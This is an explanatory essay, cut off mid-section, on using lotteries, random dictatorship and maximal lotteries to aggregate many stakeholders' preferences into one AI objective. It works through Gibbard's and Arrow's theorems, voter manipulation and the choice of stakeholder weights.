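# Using lotteries and random dictatorship to set an AI's objective for many people

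## Why use chance to combine many people's values

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. Economists, philosophers and political scientists developed it mainly for elections and public policy. It applies just as well to an AI system that many people have to share, because somebody must decide what the system will aim at and the people affected want different things. Most rules in the theory select a single winner. Probabilistic social choice, a smaller branch, covers rules that give each option a probability and then choose one by random draw. The simplest such rule is to draw one person's ballot at random and adopt its first choice.

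### From many people's values to one objective

The idea of taking an AI's values from society as a whole predates today's chatbots. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, found it in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on the views people would hold if they were as smart as the AI. He also found it in work on machines that learn ethics from the people around them, roughly as children do. Baum objected that both literatures contained little on how to combine people's views. Society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover, so designers have to decide before the system starts whose views count, how to find those views out, and how to merge them. Even a system instructed to work out for itself who gets a say would need a procedure for doing so, much as women in the United States first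 got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Chance can be used to merge many people's values into an objective for an AI. Suppose the other two decisions have already been made, so we have a list of stakeholders (the people or groups whose values count in setting the objective) and know what each of them wants. The options might be rival sets of principles for training a chatbot, or rival goals for a more independent system.

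A stakeholder's preference is a ranking of the options from best to worst, here without ties. The profile is the list of everyone's preferences. A voting rule turns any profile into a result, and designers have to choose the rule without knowing what the profile will be. A ranking leaves out how much a person minds getting their second choice. Utility adds this information by giving each option a number. Two people who both rank x, y, z could have very different utilities, such as 1, 0.9 and 0 for one person and 1, 0.1 and 0 for the other.

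### A majority circle and two theorems

In the cycle profile, twelve people rank three options: four rank them a, b, c; three rank them b, c, a; and five rank them c, a, b. The natural first step is to vote on the options two at a time.

| Vote | For the first | For the second | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 9 | 3 | 6/12 |
| b against c | 7 | 5 | 2/12 |
| c against a | 8 | 4 | 4/12 |

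The majority margin between two options is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Majorities here prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, even though each of the twelve people has consistent preferences. Because of this cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option head to head. Whichever option a rule picks, a majority prefers another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785.

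One might hope that a cleverer method than pairwise voting would avoid it. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little room there is for one. He looked for a method that takes in rankings and gives back a collective ranking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible profile.
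- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always matches.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.

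Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the table shows.

Another difficulty is that people can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, even when the group needs only a single winner and not a full ranking. Suppose the twelve people use an instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers its ballots to their next choice, and counts again. In the cycle profile, b is eliminated with three first places, its ballots go to c, and c beats a 8 to 4. But if one of the four people who rank a, b, c pretends to rank b first, a has three first places, b has four and c has five. Then a is eliminated, its three ballots go to b, and b beats c 7 to 5, which the person who lied prefers to c winning.

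Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, writing in 1975, independently proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that selects one option from ranked ballots without using chance. Such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, only if it has at most two possible outcomes or a dictator, a person who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.

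Gibbard's 1973 result covers only voting systems that don't use chance, so it doesn't apply to a rule that draws its winner at random. Whether any such rule is attractive is a separate question, and Gibbard's later answer to it was discouraging.

### Two people and a coin

A simpler argument for chance needs no theorem. Suppose Ann wants x, Ben wants y, and there are no other people or options. Two demands seem hard to refuse. The result should not depend on who holds which preference (anonymity), and the rule should not favour either option in advance (neutrality).

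Suppose Ann and Ben cast one ballot for x and one for y, and a rule names x. If they exchange preferences, there is still one ballot for each option, so anonymity requires the rule to name x again. But exchanging their preferences has the same effect as exchanging the labels x and y, so neutrality requires the rule to name y. No rule that names one winner can satisfy both requirements. A fair coin can, because x and y each keep a half chance under either exchange. Brandt (2017) opens *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of the field, with this case and notes that familiar rules such as plurality voting are deterministic only when there is no tie, since officials usually break ties by drawing lots.

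A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of options with probabilities that add up to one. Ann and Ben's coin is the lottery that gives x and y a probability of one half each. It treats them identically if we judge it ex ante (by their chances before the draw), but gives one of them everything and the other nothing if we judge it ex post (by what they got after the draw). Much of the disagreement about using lotteries for serious decisions is over which of these judgements should count.

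Except when it only breaks ties, using chance can reduce the average share of people who get what they want. Suppose two people out of three prefer x. Majority rule gives two thirds of the people what they want. A lottery that gives each option a probability equal to its share of support does so for 5/9 on average, because each of the two has a 2/3 chance of getting their way and the third person has a 1/3 chance. Brandt gives this example and adds that the lottery gives the minority some chance of getting its way, while majority rule gives it none. The majority, however, risks living with an outcome that most people opposed.

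### How a person compares two lotteries

Judging whether a lottery is good for someone, or whether they gained by lying, requires an account of how people rank lotteries. The standard account is expected utility, in which a person multiplies each option's utility by its probability, adds the results, and prefers the lottery with the larger total.

The second running example, the compromise profile, shows why the numerical values matter. There are 100 people and three options. Sixty people value A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0. The other forty value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The 0.9 means that a person in the larger group finds C exactly as good as a draw with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of B. Treating one person's 1 as worth as much as another's is a further assumption, and Arrow thought such comparisons meaningless. A beats both other options 60 to 40, so there is no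 majority circle and A is the Condorcet winner. But A gives forty people their worst option, while C would give everyone something they like nearly as much as their favourite.

The case for C is hard to see from the rankings alone. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, imagined a club of 101 members choosing one entertainment for everybody. Fifty are football fanatics, fifty are ballet lovers and one likes musical comedy. Both large groups rank the musical second, but only barely ahead of their worst option. In pairwise votes the musical wins 51 to 50 against each rival, yet a fifty-fifty draw between football and ballet would beat it 100 to 1. These two groups rank the options in the same pattern as the two groups in the compromise profile (own favourite, middle option, the other side's favourite). But the coin is much better than the middle option for them,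 whereas in the compromise profile it is much worse, at 0.5 against the middle option's 0.9.

Often a designer has only rankings, either because nobody collected utilities or because nobody trusts them. Stochastic dominance is the comparison that needs nothing more. One lottery dominates another, for a given person, if for every option x it gives at least as high a probability of getting x or something the person likes better. For someone who ranks a, b, c, an even chance of a or c dominates an even chance of b or c. To see why the test works without numbers, write the expected utility of a lottery for this person as

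u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] × P(b or better) + [u(a) − u(b)] × P(a).

Both brackets are positive for any utilities that fit the ranking. So if both probabilities are at least as high under one lottery as under another, so is the expected utility. Conversely, a lottery with at least as high an expected utility for every such utility function must dominate the other.

But many pairs of lotteries cannot be compared this way. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) gives the example of b for certain and an equal chance of a, b and c, neither of which dominates the other. The club's choice between the musical and the coin is another example, because rankings alone cannot show which option any of the hundred people in the two large groups would prefer.

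This affects what "efficient" and "strategyproof" mean once chance is involved. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody worse off. A rule is ex post efficient if it gives no probability to options that fail this test. Ex ante efficiency is stricter, because it also requires that no other lottery be better for somebody and worse for nobody. In the compromise profile, a coin toss between A and B is ex post efficient, since moving away from either result would hurt somebody. It is not ex ante efficient, because everyone would prefer C to the coin toss.

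Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, set a strict standard for whether people can gain by lying about their rankings. A rule fails if any misreport could raise a person's expected utility under even one utility function that fits their true ranking. Brandt and Lederer study a weaker standard, which a rule fails only if a misreport raises expected utility under all such functions. More rules meet the weaker standard, but a person with particular utilities may still gain by lying. "Strategyproof" without a qualifier usually means Gibbard's version.

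### What a lottery does to Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is harder to get around than Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, and allowing lotteries is not enough by itself. If people compare lotteries by expected utility, and the collective preference must also take the form of an expected utility, the impossibility still holds whenever there are at least four options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) credits this result to Kalai and Schmeidler (1977) and Hylland (1980).

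Zeckhauser had already found a version of this problem. Suppose the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet. The coin toss beats the musical, 100 to 1. Certain football beats the coin toss, 51 to 50, because the football fans and the lover of musicals all prefer it. The musical beats football, 51 to 50. The votes again form a cycle, which now includes a lottery.

Brandl and Brandt don't require the collective preference to be an ordering. They allow it to contain cycles and ask only that every set of lotteries under consideration have a best member, which is possible because lotteries, unlike separate options, can be mixed in any proportion. They also replace expected utility for individuals with a different rule, under which a person prefers one lottery to another if, drawing once from each, the first is more likely to give the option they like better. With these changes, exactly one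 method satisfies efficiency and independence while treating people alike, and it leads to the maximal lotteries that Kreweras and Fishburn had proposed on other grounds.

The second change is a real concession, because a single person's preferences over lotteries can then form a cycle too. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) gives an example of someone who ranks a, b, c, d from best to worst. This person prefers c for certain to a lottery with 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, because the lottery gives d three times in five. They prefer that lottery to a second one, with 3/5 on b and 2/5 on d, because the first gives the better outcome with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.36. But they also prefer the second lottery to c for certain. Someone who thinks a reasonable person must maximise expected utility will not accept this escape.

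### Early history, and the decisions a designer faces

Ancient Athens filled public offices by lot, and considered this a mark of democracy, long before there was a formal theory of the practice. The formal work began in the 1960s. The mathematician Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, but his work received little attention. Zeckhauser's 1969 paper began the study of voting with lotteries as candidates. In 1977 Gibbard identified which rules that use chance are strategyproof. The best known is random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) independently proposed Kreweras's rule and studied it in detail. By Brandt's account, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have each rediscovered the rule or a variant since. Aziz (2020) argues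 for wider use of the probabilistic approach but concedes that many people dislike settling important matters by chance. He sees it as especially useful where the probabilities can represent shares of time or money.

Anyone designing such a rule for an AI first has to decide how to set the probabilities. The simplest method is to draw one person at random and let them decide, but it handles compromises poorly. Alternatives include computing a lottery from majority comparisons, using rules that guarantee each group a share, and bargaining with a random draw as the fallback. The designer then has to work out how to train a language model on a randomised rule, and choose between drawing once, drawing many times and dividing control. If the plan is a single irreversible draw, the designer also has to ask whether it would be fair and whether the losers would abide by it.

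## Drawing one person to decide: random dictatorship

Random dictatorship picks one stakeholder by lot and carries out that person's first choice. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the weights. Each stakeholder gets a weight, which is their chance of winning the draw. The weights add up to one, and nobody may change them once voting starts.
2. Collect first choices. Each stakeholder names a favourite from the list of options. The rule needs neither full rankings nor utilities.
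3. Draw one stakeholder, using the weights as probabilities.
4. Carry out the option that this person named, for instance by training the AI on the set of principles they chose.

An option's probability is therefore the total weight of the people who name it. With equal weights, the probabilities in the cycle profile are 4/12 for a, 3/12 for b and 5/12 for c. The "dictator" makes one choice from the list and has no power afterwards, unless the option they choose gives them some.

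Under random dictatorship, nobody can gain by lying. If the draw picks someone else, your ballot makes no difference, and if it picks you, you get whatever you named. Under an instant runoff, one of the four people who rank a, b, c could get a better result by pretending to like b best. Under random dictatorship, the same lie moves 1/12 of the probability from that person's first choice to their second.

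### Gibbard's theorem

Many other rules use chance, and one might expect some of them to be equally safe from lying. Gibbard proved in 1977 that none are, if they also meet a weak efficiency condition. The theorem is about rules that turn rankings into a lottery, and it assumes the following:

- There are at least three options.
- Everyone ranks the options without ties, and the rule works for every possible profile.
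- The rule is strategyproof by Gibbard's strict standard, whatever utilities lie behind people's rankings.
- The rule is ex post efficient, so an option has no chance if everyone ranks some other option above it.

Every rule that meets these conditions is a random dictatorship, with the same weights for every profile. The weights can be unequal, and in an ordinary dictatorship one person has all the weight. If the rule must also be anonymous, the weights must be equal. The theorem holds only with at least three options, because with two, a majority vote is both strategyproof and efficient. Gibbard credits this form of the result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

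Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, replace efficiency with an even weaker condition, that each option wins for certain under at least one profile. They also found an exception to the theorem. If the number of people is odd and the profile is sure to have a Condorcet winner, always choosing that winner is strategyproof too. But a designer usually can't rule out a majority circle before seeing the ballots, and in the compromise profile the Condorcet winner is A, which forty people like least.

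Letting the rule return a set of options, with the final choice left for later, doesn't help either. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the theorem to such rules. If they are strategyproof and respect unanimity, they put all their probability on single options that are someone's first choice.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the smallest possible lie, swapping two neighbouring options in one's ranking. For example, someone whose true ranking is a, b, c, d reports a, c, b, d.

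The lie cannot change the probability of a. If it raised that probability, a person who cared about almost nothing except getting a would gain by it. If it lowered that probability, a person whose true ranking was a, c, b, d would gain by telling the opposite lie. The same argument, applied to the chance of getting one of a, b or c, shows that the probability of d cannot change either. So the lie can only move probability between b and c, and it can't move any from c to b, because the liar prefers b and would gain.

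Gibbard called rules with these two properties localized and non-perverse, and showed that they are exactly the strategyproof ones. A person can turn their true ranking into any false one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring options, each time moving an option above one they really prefer. Under a localized and non-perverse rule, each swap either changes nothing or shifts probability from the better option to the worse one, so a false ranking never helps them.

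Gibbard then showed that the amount of probability an exchange moves is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on that person's own ranking and one that depends only on how people rank the two exchanged options against each other. Adding up these parts over all possible exchanges gives his broader theorem that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over one-person rules, which depend on a single ballot, and two-option rules, which choose between two fixed options. He called these unilateral and duple schemes.

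Some of these rules are not dictatorships. For example, one could draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, or draw a ballot and carry out its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3.

Efficiency rules out both kinds of rule. A rule confined to x and y must choose one of them even when everyone prefers z. If a one-person rule sometimes gives y a chance when its person prefers x, it gives y the same chance when everyone else prefers x too, because it ignores their ballots. This leaves only a lottery over dictators, which draws one person at random and chooses that person's favorite.

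If the efficiency condition is relaxed only slightly, a strategyproof rule must still be close to random dictatorship. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) proved in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that the less chance such a rule gives to options that everyone ranks below the same other option, the closer it must be to random dictatorship. With three options, if no such option ever gets more than a 1/30 chance, the rule must be at least 90 per cent random dictatorship.

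Gibbard described every mixture of one-person and two-option rules as "grossly defective" for making community decisions. Brandt and colleagues consider random dictatorship with equal weights very fair compared with having a fixed dictator, but they object that it leaves no room for compromise.

### The compromise that the draw misses

In the compromise profile, sixty people name A and forty name B. Nobody names C, so random dictatorship cannot select it. Members of the larger group have an expected utility of 0.6 and members of the smaller group 0.4, although C would give everyone 0.9. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a more extreme example with 1,000 people, who each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice. Random dictatorship never selects that second choice.

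The other strategyproof rules do give C a chance:

| Rule | A | B | C | Larger group's expected utility | Smaller group's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot, take its first choice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Draw a ballot, take its first choice (2/3) or second (1/3) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Draw two options, hold a majority vote | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
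| Choose C for certain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Here everyone would be better off if the drawn ballot's second choice had a one-third chance. But even when all hundred people agree on the best option, it would then have only a two-thirds chance of winning. That seems a very serious drawback for a decision that nobody can reverse, though a designer confident that first choices would be polarised and second choices shared might consider accepting it.

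The majority vote between two random options has the same defect, since the draw may leave out the unanimous favourite. It gives A a 2/3 chance. Brandt and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a higher chance than that with three options, or a chance above 1/5 with ten.

Everyone would still prefer C to random dictatorship if C were worth less than 0.9, as long as it was worth more than 0.6 to the larger group and more than 0.4 to the smaller one. Gibbard used a profile like this to prove that, when there are at least three options, any strategyproof rule that is ex ante efficient for every set of utilities that fits the rankings must be an outright dictatorship. Whenever two or more people have a chance of winning the draw, there are utilities under which all of them would prefer some middle option to the draw.

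Yet when economists call random dictatorship efficient, they often mean more than ex post efficiency. They mean that no other lottery is better for everyone by stochastic dominance, which compares lotteries using only people's rankings. Here, such a lottery would have to give A, the larger group's favourite, a probability of at least 0.6 and B, the smaller group's favourite, at least 0.4. Those add up to one, so it would be the same lottery. The argument works for any profile without ties, as Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) note in a more general form in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*.

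This kind of efficiency is worth having, but it is based on rankings, which don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If C were worth 0.1 to everyone instead of 0.9, the ballots would stay the same, but drawing one person to decide would be much better than choosing C.

### Asking people how much they care

The obvious remedy is to collect utilities, so that the rule can identify a good compromise. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended his analysis beyond ranked ballots to procedures that give each person any finite number of possible moves. Aanund Hylland extended it to infinitely many moves in an unpublished 1980 paper.

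Hylland's theorem, as Dutta and colleagues state it, concerns rules in which each person reports a utility for every option, scaled so that their one favourite is worth 1 and their worst option 0. If there are at least three options, the rule is strategyproof, and an option that is everyone's favourite always wins, then the rule is a random dictatorship. The utilities people report therefore have no effect beyond identifying their first choice.

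A sensible-looking rule can reward lying. Suppose a rule draws one ballot at random unless some option is better for everybody than the draw, in which case it picks that option. In the compromise profile it picks C, as one would hope. Now suppose there are only two people. Ann values A at 1, C at 0.5 and B at 0, while Ben values B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0. If both are honest, the draw is between A and B. It is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.95 to Ben, and no option is better for both of them. But Ann can claim that C is her favourite and that A is worth 0.9 to her. The draw would then be between C and B, which is worth 0.5 to each of them on the reported utilities. A is worth 0.9 to each, so the rule picks A and Ann gets her true favourite for certain.

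Dutta, Peters and Sen tried to give a short proof of Hylland's theorem in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, but it has a gap. In an erratum (2008), they conceded that one step exchanged two limits without justification, and they could repair it only by adding an assumption. The theorem does not depend on that proof. Nandeibam (2013), in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, reached a closely related result by a different method.

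The original paper by Dutta and colleagues also examined a possible exception: other strategyproof rules exist if people cannot perceive very small differences in value, so that the values they give any two options are either equal or at least some fixed amount apart. But as that amount shrinks towards zero, any sequence of such rules that converges must converge to a random dictatorship.

Another result helps explain why reported intensity is so hard to use. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) considers rules whose result changes smoothly, in a precise sense, when someone changes their utilities but not their ranking. If such a rule is strategyproof, these changes in utilities don't affect the result at all. A strategyproof rule whose result can jump can respond to intensity. For example, it could offer someone who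 ranks a, b, c a choice between two fixed lotteries. One gives a, b and c chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the other gives them chances of 0, 3/4 and 1/4. People who care more about the gap between a and b than about the gap between b and c will take the first lottery. But both lotteries give c at least a 1/4 chance, even if everyone likes it least.

### When people are indifferent

Gibbard's theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, which is implausible when the options are a long list of possible objectives for an AI. Someone who cares only about how a system answers medical questions may have no preference between two sets of principles that differ only on copyright. If the draw picks this person, they may have several first choices.

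Random serial dictatorship deals with this by putting people in a random order instead of drawing one person. The first person keeps all their favourite options and discards the rest. The second keeps their favourites among what is left, and so on. If several options remain at the end, the rule picks one of them at random. The procedure is easy to run, although computing each option's exact probability beforehand can be very hard.

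This rule can select a compromise if the ties are exact. In the compromise profile, C ties with A for the larger group if that group values C at 1 instead of 0.9. Then, if a member of the larger group comes first, A and C survive until the order reaches someone from the smaller group, who chooses C. This gives C a 0.6 chance and B a 0.4 chance. If the smaller group also values C at 1, C wins for certain. But if both groups value C at 0.999 and everyone answers precisely, C again has no chance.

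Random serial dictatorship is still strategyproof and ex post efficient, but it can be inefficient in a way that even rankings reveal. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four people, in which brackets mark ties:

- Person 1: (a, c), then b, then d
- Person 2: (b, d), then a, then c
- Person 3: a, d, b, c
- Person 4: b, c, a, d

The rule gives a and b a 5/12 chance each, and c and d a 1/12 chance each. All four people would do better with a fair coin between a and b, whatever utilities are consistent with their rankings. For example, the coin keeps person 3's total chance of a or d the same, but raises the chance of a and removes the chance of c.

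Brandl and colleagues proved that with at least four people and at least four options, every extension of random dictatorship that treats all people alike and all options alike is sometimes inefficient in this way or lets someone gain by lying. This holds even under the weaker standard of strategyproofness.

A stronger theorem from 2018 covers all rules, whether or not they agree with random dictatorship when there are no ties. Its original proof was computer-generated, with 14 pages and 47 profiles, and its discoverers verified it with proof-checking software. Brandt and Lederer have since found a proof that uses 13 profiles and takes less than two pages.

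Nandeibam's result covers indifference as well as utilities. Strategyproofness and unanimity still imply what he calls a weak random dictatorship, in which each person has some chance of being drawn, and the result must be one of the drawn person's favourites. The theorem doesn't specify how to choose among those favourites. Random serial dictatorship is a reasonable default because it lets other people decide between options the drawn person likes equally. Requiring people to break ties on their ballots would prevent this.

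### Settling for weaker protection against lying

Brandt and Lederer showed in 2024 that, when rankings have no ties, a large family of rules meets the weaker standard, under which a lie counts as a violation only if it helps the person regardless of their utilities.

One such rule squares the number of first choices each option receives and sets the probabilities in proportion to the results. In the compromise profile, this raises A's chance from 0.60 to 0.69, and using the tenth power raises it to 0.98. By raising the power, a designer can come as close as they like to always choosing the option with the most first choices. Another rule that passes the weaker test chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws from all the options with equal chances.

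Some people can still gain by lying under these rules. Suppose that among twelve people, one ranks a first, b second and c third, five put b first, and six put c first. If each option's chance is proportional to the square of its first-place votes, the chances of a, b and c are 1/62, 25/62 and 36/62. If the person who prefers a votes for b instead, b and c each have a chance of 1/2. For someone who values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, this raises expected utility from 0.38 to 0.45. The same lie would lower expected utility for someone who values b at 0.1, which is why the rule passes.

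Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, examines which people could gain by lying. One of the rules he studies picks an option for certain if all but k people put it first, and otherwise draws a ballot as usual. Suppose there are a hundred people and k is 5. Ninety-four put x first, five put z first, and the last person ranks y, x, z. If that person is honest, x has a 0.94 chance, y 0.01 and z 0.05. If they put x first instead, x is certain to be chosen. They gain by lying if they value x at more than 1/6 on a scale where z is 0 and y is 1.

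In general, this rule is safe for exactly those people whose gap in value between first and second choice is at least k times the gap between second and last. With k = 40, the rule would certainly pick A in the compromise profile, but would be safe only for people who value their second choice at 1/41 or less.

Lederer also proved a limit on every ex post efficient rule. If the rule must be safe for people who like their top two options almost equally, it can give an option little more probability than its share of first choices. With utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, as in the compromise profile, it can give an option that sixty people in a hundred put first a probability of at most about 0.82. This limit falls towards 0.6 as the utility of the second choice approaches that of the first.

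These rules make the result less random, which is an advantage when one draw settles everything, but they do much less to produce compromise. In the compromise profile, squaring the counts and choosing the Condorcet winner both favour A and still give C no chance of being chosen.

### Who gets a ticket

Gibbard's theorem does not determine the weights, so a designer has to justify them on other grounds. It also does not determine who belongs on the list of stakeholders. People who cannot vote, such as young children and future generations, have no influence unless someone is entered in the draw on their behalf.

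The simplest choice is to give each person one ticket, which produces the 60:40 draw in the compromise profile. If each group gets one ticket instead, A and B have equal chances. This might appeal to someone who sees the groups as rival communities and wants to protect the smaller one.

But giving each group one ticket rewards splitting. If the forty people divide into two organisations that both want B, they hold two of the three tickets, and B's chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The larger group can then split too. A designer can remove this incentive by weighting each group by its membership, so that a group of forty has a weight of 0.4 and two groups of twenty have 0.2 each. This fits the theorem's proof, in which Dutta and colleagues merge two people into a single voter whose weight is the sum of their separate weights.

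Weighting by membership lets a group improve its chances by adding members. If the forty people register forty false identities, they hold 80 tickets out of 140 and B's chance becomes 4/7. Anyone running the draw needs a way to check identities and a closing date for the register. The problem would be especially severe if AI systems could hold tickets, since copying a program is much easier than recruiting a person.

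Splitting an option into nearly identical versions, by contrast, does not raise its total chance of being chosen. If A comes in two such versions and the larger group divides evenly between them, each has a 0.3 chance and together they still have 0.6.

Weights can be unequal for good reasons, such as when a decision affects some people far more than others, but they must not depend on the ballots. Suppose a designer tries to protect minorities by giving an equal chance to every option that at least one person puts first. In the compromise profile, A and B then each have a 1/2 chance. But if one member of the larger group falsely claims to like C best, each of the three options has a 1/3 chance, and that person's expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.63. This lie helps everybody, but if the other ninety-nine people hated C, a single person could still take a third of the probability away from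 the options the others wanted.

The same problem can arise less visibly. A designer might survey people, sort them into clusters by their answers, and give every cluster the same weight. Respondents could then gain by giving answers that place them in a small cluster. If the weights depended on how strongly people say a decision affects them, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Basing the weights on population figures or independent evidence of who bears the consequences is safer, as long as the designer sets the weights before anyone votes and voters cannot manipulate that evidence.

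## Computing a maximal lottery from majority comparisons

A maximal lottery uses people's full rankings, through majority votes between every pair of options, while random dictatorship uses only their first choices. However, people can sometimes gain by lying about their rankings in a maximal lottery, because Gibbard's theorem shows that random dictatorship is the only efficient rule that prevents this.

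A lottery is maximal if its expected majority margin against every other lottery is at least zero. This means that if we draw one option from a maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, a randomly chosen person is at least as likely to prefer the first option as the second.

### From ballots to probabilities

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a ranking from each stakeholder, or at least enough comparisons to know what share of people prefer each option to each other option.
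2. For every pair of options, work out m(x, y), the majority margin of x over y.
3. Put the margins in a square table with a row and a column for each option. The diagonal is zero, and m(y, x) is always −m(x, y).
4. Find probabilities p(x) that add up to one, such that for every option y the sum of p(x) × m(x, y) over all x is at least zero.
5. Draw one option with those probabilities.

Checking single options is enough in step 4, because the margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against the options in it. Linear programming, a standard way to maximise a quantity under linear constraints, finds the probabilities quickly even for a long list of options.

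Such probabilities always exist, which can be shown with a game. Two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option wins the majority vote collects the margin from the other. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every such game has a value v. The first player can choose a lottery that secures at least v on average, whatever the second does, and the second can choose one that holds the first to at most v on average. The game is therefore worth −v to the second player. But the two players are in identical positions, so it must be worth the same to both, which means v is zero. The first player's best lottery therefore never loses on average, as step 4 requires.

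If the number of people is odd and nobody is indifferent between options, there is exactly one maximal lottery. With an even number, there may be several. For Ann and Ben, who disagree about x and y, every lottery over the two is maximal, so the designer needs to decide beforehand that tied options get equal chances.

### The cycle profile

In the cycle profile, four people rank a, b, c; three rank b, c, a; and five rank c, a, b. The table of margins is:

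| | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| c | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |

Any lottery ties with itself. So if a lottery never loses to a single option, it must tie exactly with each option to which it gives a chance. Suppose all three options have a chance. Then:

- against a: −p(b)/2 + p(c)/3 = 0
- against b: p(a)/2 − p(c)/6 = 0
- against c: −p(a)/3 + p(b)/6 = 0

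The third equation makes p(b) twice p(a), and the second makes p(c) three times p(a). The maximal lottery is therefore 1/6 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/2 for c. Against a, the lottery picks b a third of the time and loses by 1/2, and it picks c half the time and wins by 1/3. Multiplying each probability by its margin gives 1/6 in both cases, so the loss and the win cancel. They also cancel against b, where both products are 1/12, and against c, where both are 1/18.

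Random dictatorship gives 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12 instead. That lottery is not maximal, because choosing c for certain beats it by an expected margin of 5/72.

In any three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin in the vote between the other two. Here b beats c by 1/6, c beats a by 1/3 and a beats b by 1/2. These margins add up to one, so they are the probabilities of a, b and c respectively.

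Some versions of the rule record only which option wins each pairwise vote and discard the margins. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) gives an example of why this is a bad idea. Of a hundred people, 49 rank the options c, a, b; 48 rank them a, b, c; and 3 rank them b, c, a. Without the margins, each option has a one-third chance, although 97 people prefer a to b. With the margins, b's chance falls to 4%. The paper also proves that the version with margins is always efficient by stochastic dominance, whereas the version without them sometimes is not.

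A designer can also get close to a maximal lottery without collecting full rankings. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandt and Brandl, 2022) describes an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. In every round, a random person draws two balls, and the label they prefer wins the round. They relabel the other ball to match and put both back. Occasionally, someone gives a random ball a random label, so that no option disappears for good. With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the share of rounds that each option wins settles close to a maximal lottery, whatever was in the urn at the start.

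The process settles there because drawing two options from a maximal lottery and letting a random person choose between them gives each option the same probability it had in the lottery. With the lottery 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and the twelve people, a wins with probability 1/36 (both draws are a) plus 1/12 (a beats b) plus 1/18 (a beats c), which is 1/6 again. People can join, leave or change their minds as the process runs, and each of them only compares two options at a time. But this can take a very long time. One simulation used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds.

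### The compromise profile

In the compromise profile, A is the Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery chooses a Condorcet winner with certainty. Any lottery that gave another option a chance would lose to A on average.

The maximal lottery therefore picks A with certainty, giving sixty people a utility of 1 and forty people 0. The average is 0.6, above random dictatorship's 0.52 but far below the 0.9 that C would give everyone. A beats C because the sixty people who would each gain 0.1 outvote the forty who would each lose 0.9. Letting whole lotteries compete as candidates would not help, since the same sixty people would vote for A against any of them.

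The rule can also choose a compromise that hardly anyone wants. In Zeckhauser's club, it picks the musical with certainty, although all but one member would rather toss a coin between football and ballet. We cannot tell a middle option like the musical from one like C from majority margins alone.

The result of a maximal lottery can also change abruptly. If eleven people in the compromise profile moved from the larger group to the smaller one, B would win for certain. Under random dictatorship, the same change would raise B's chance from 0.40 to 0.51. With maximal lotteries, a dispute about who counts as a stakeholder can therefore decide which option wins.

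### What singles the rule out

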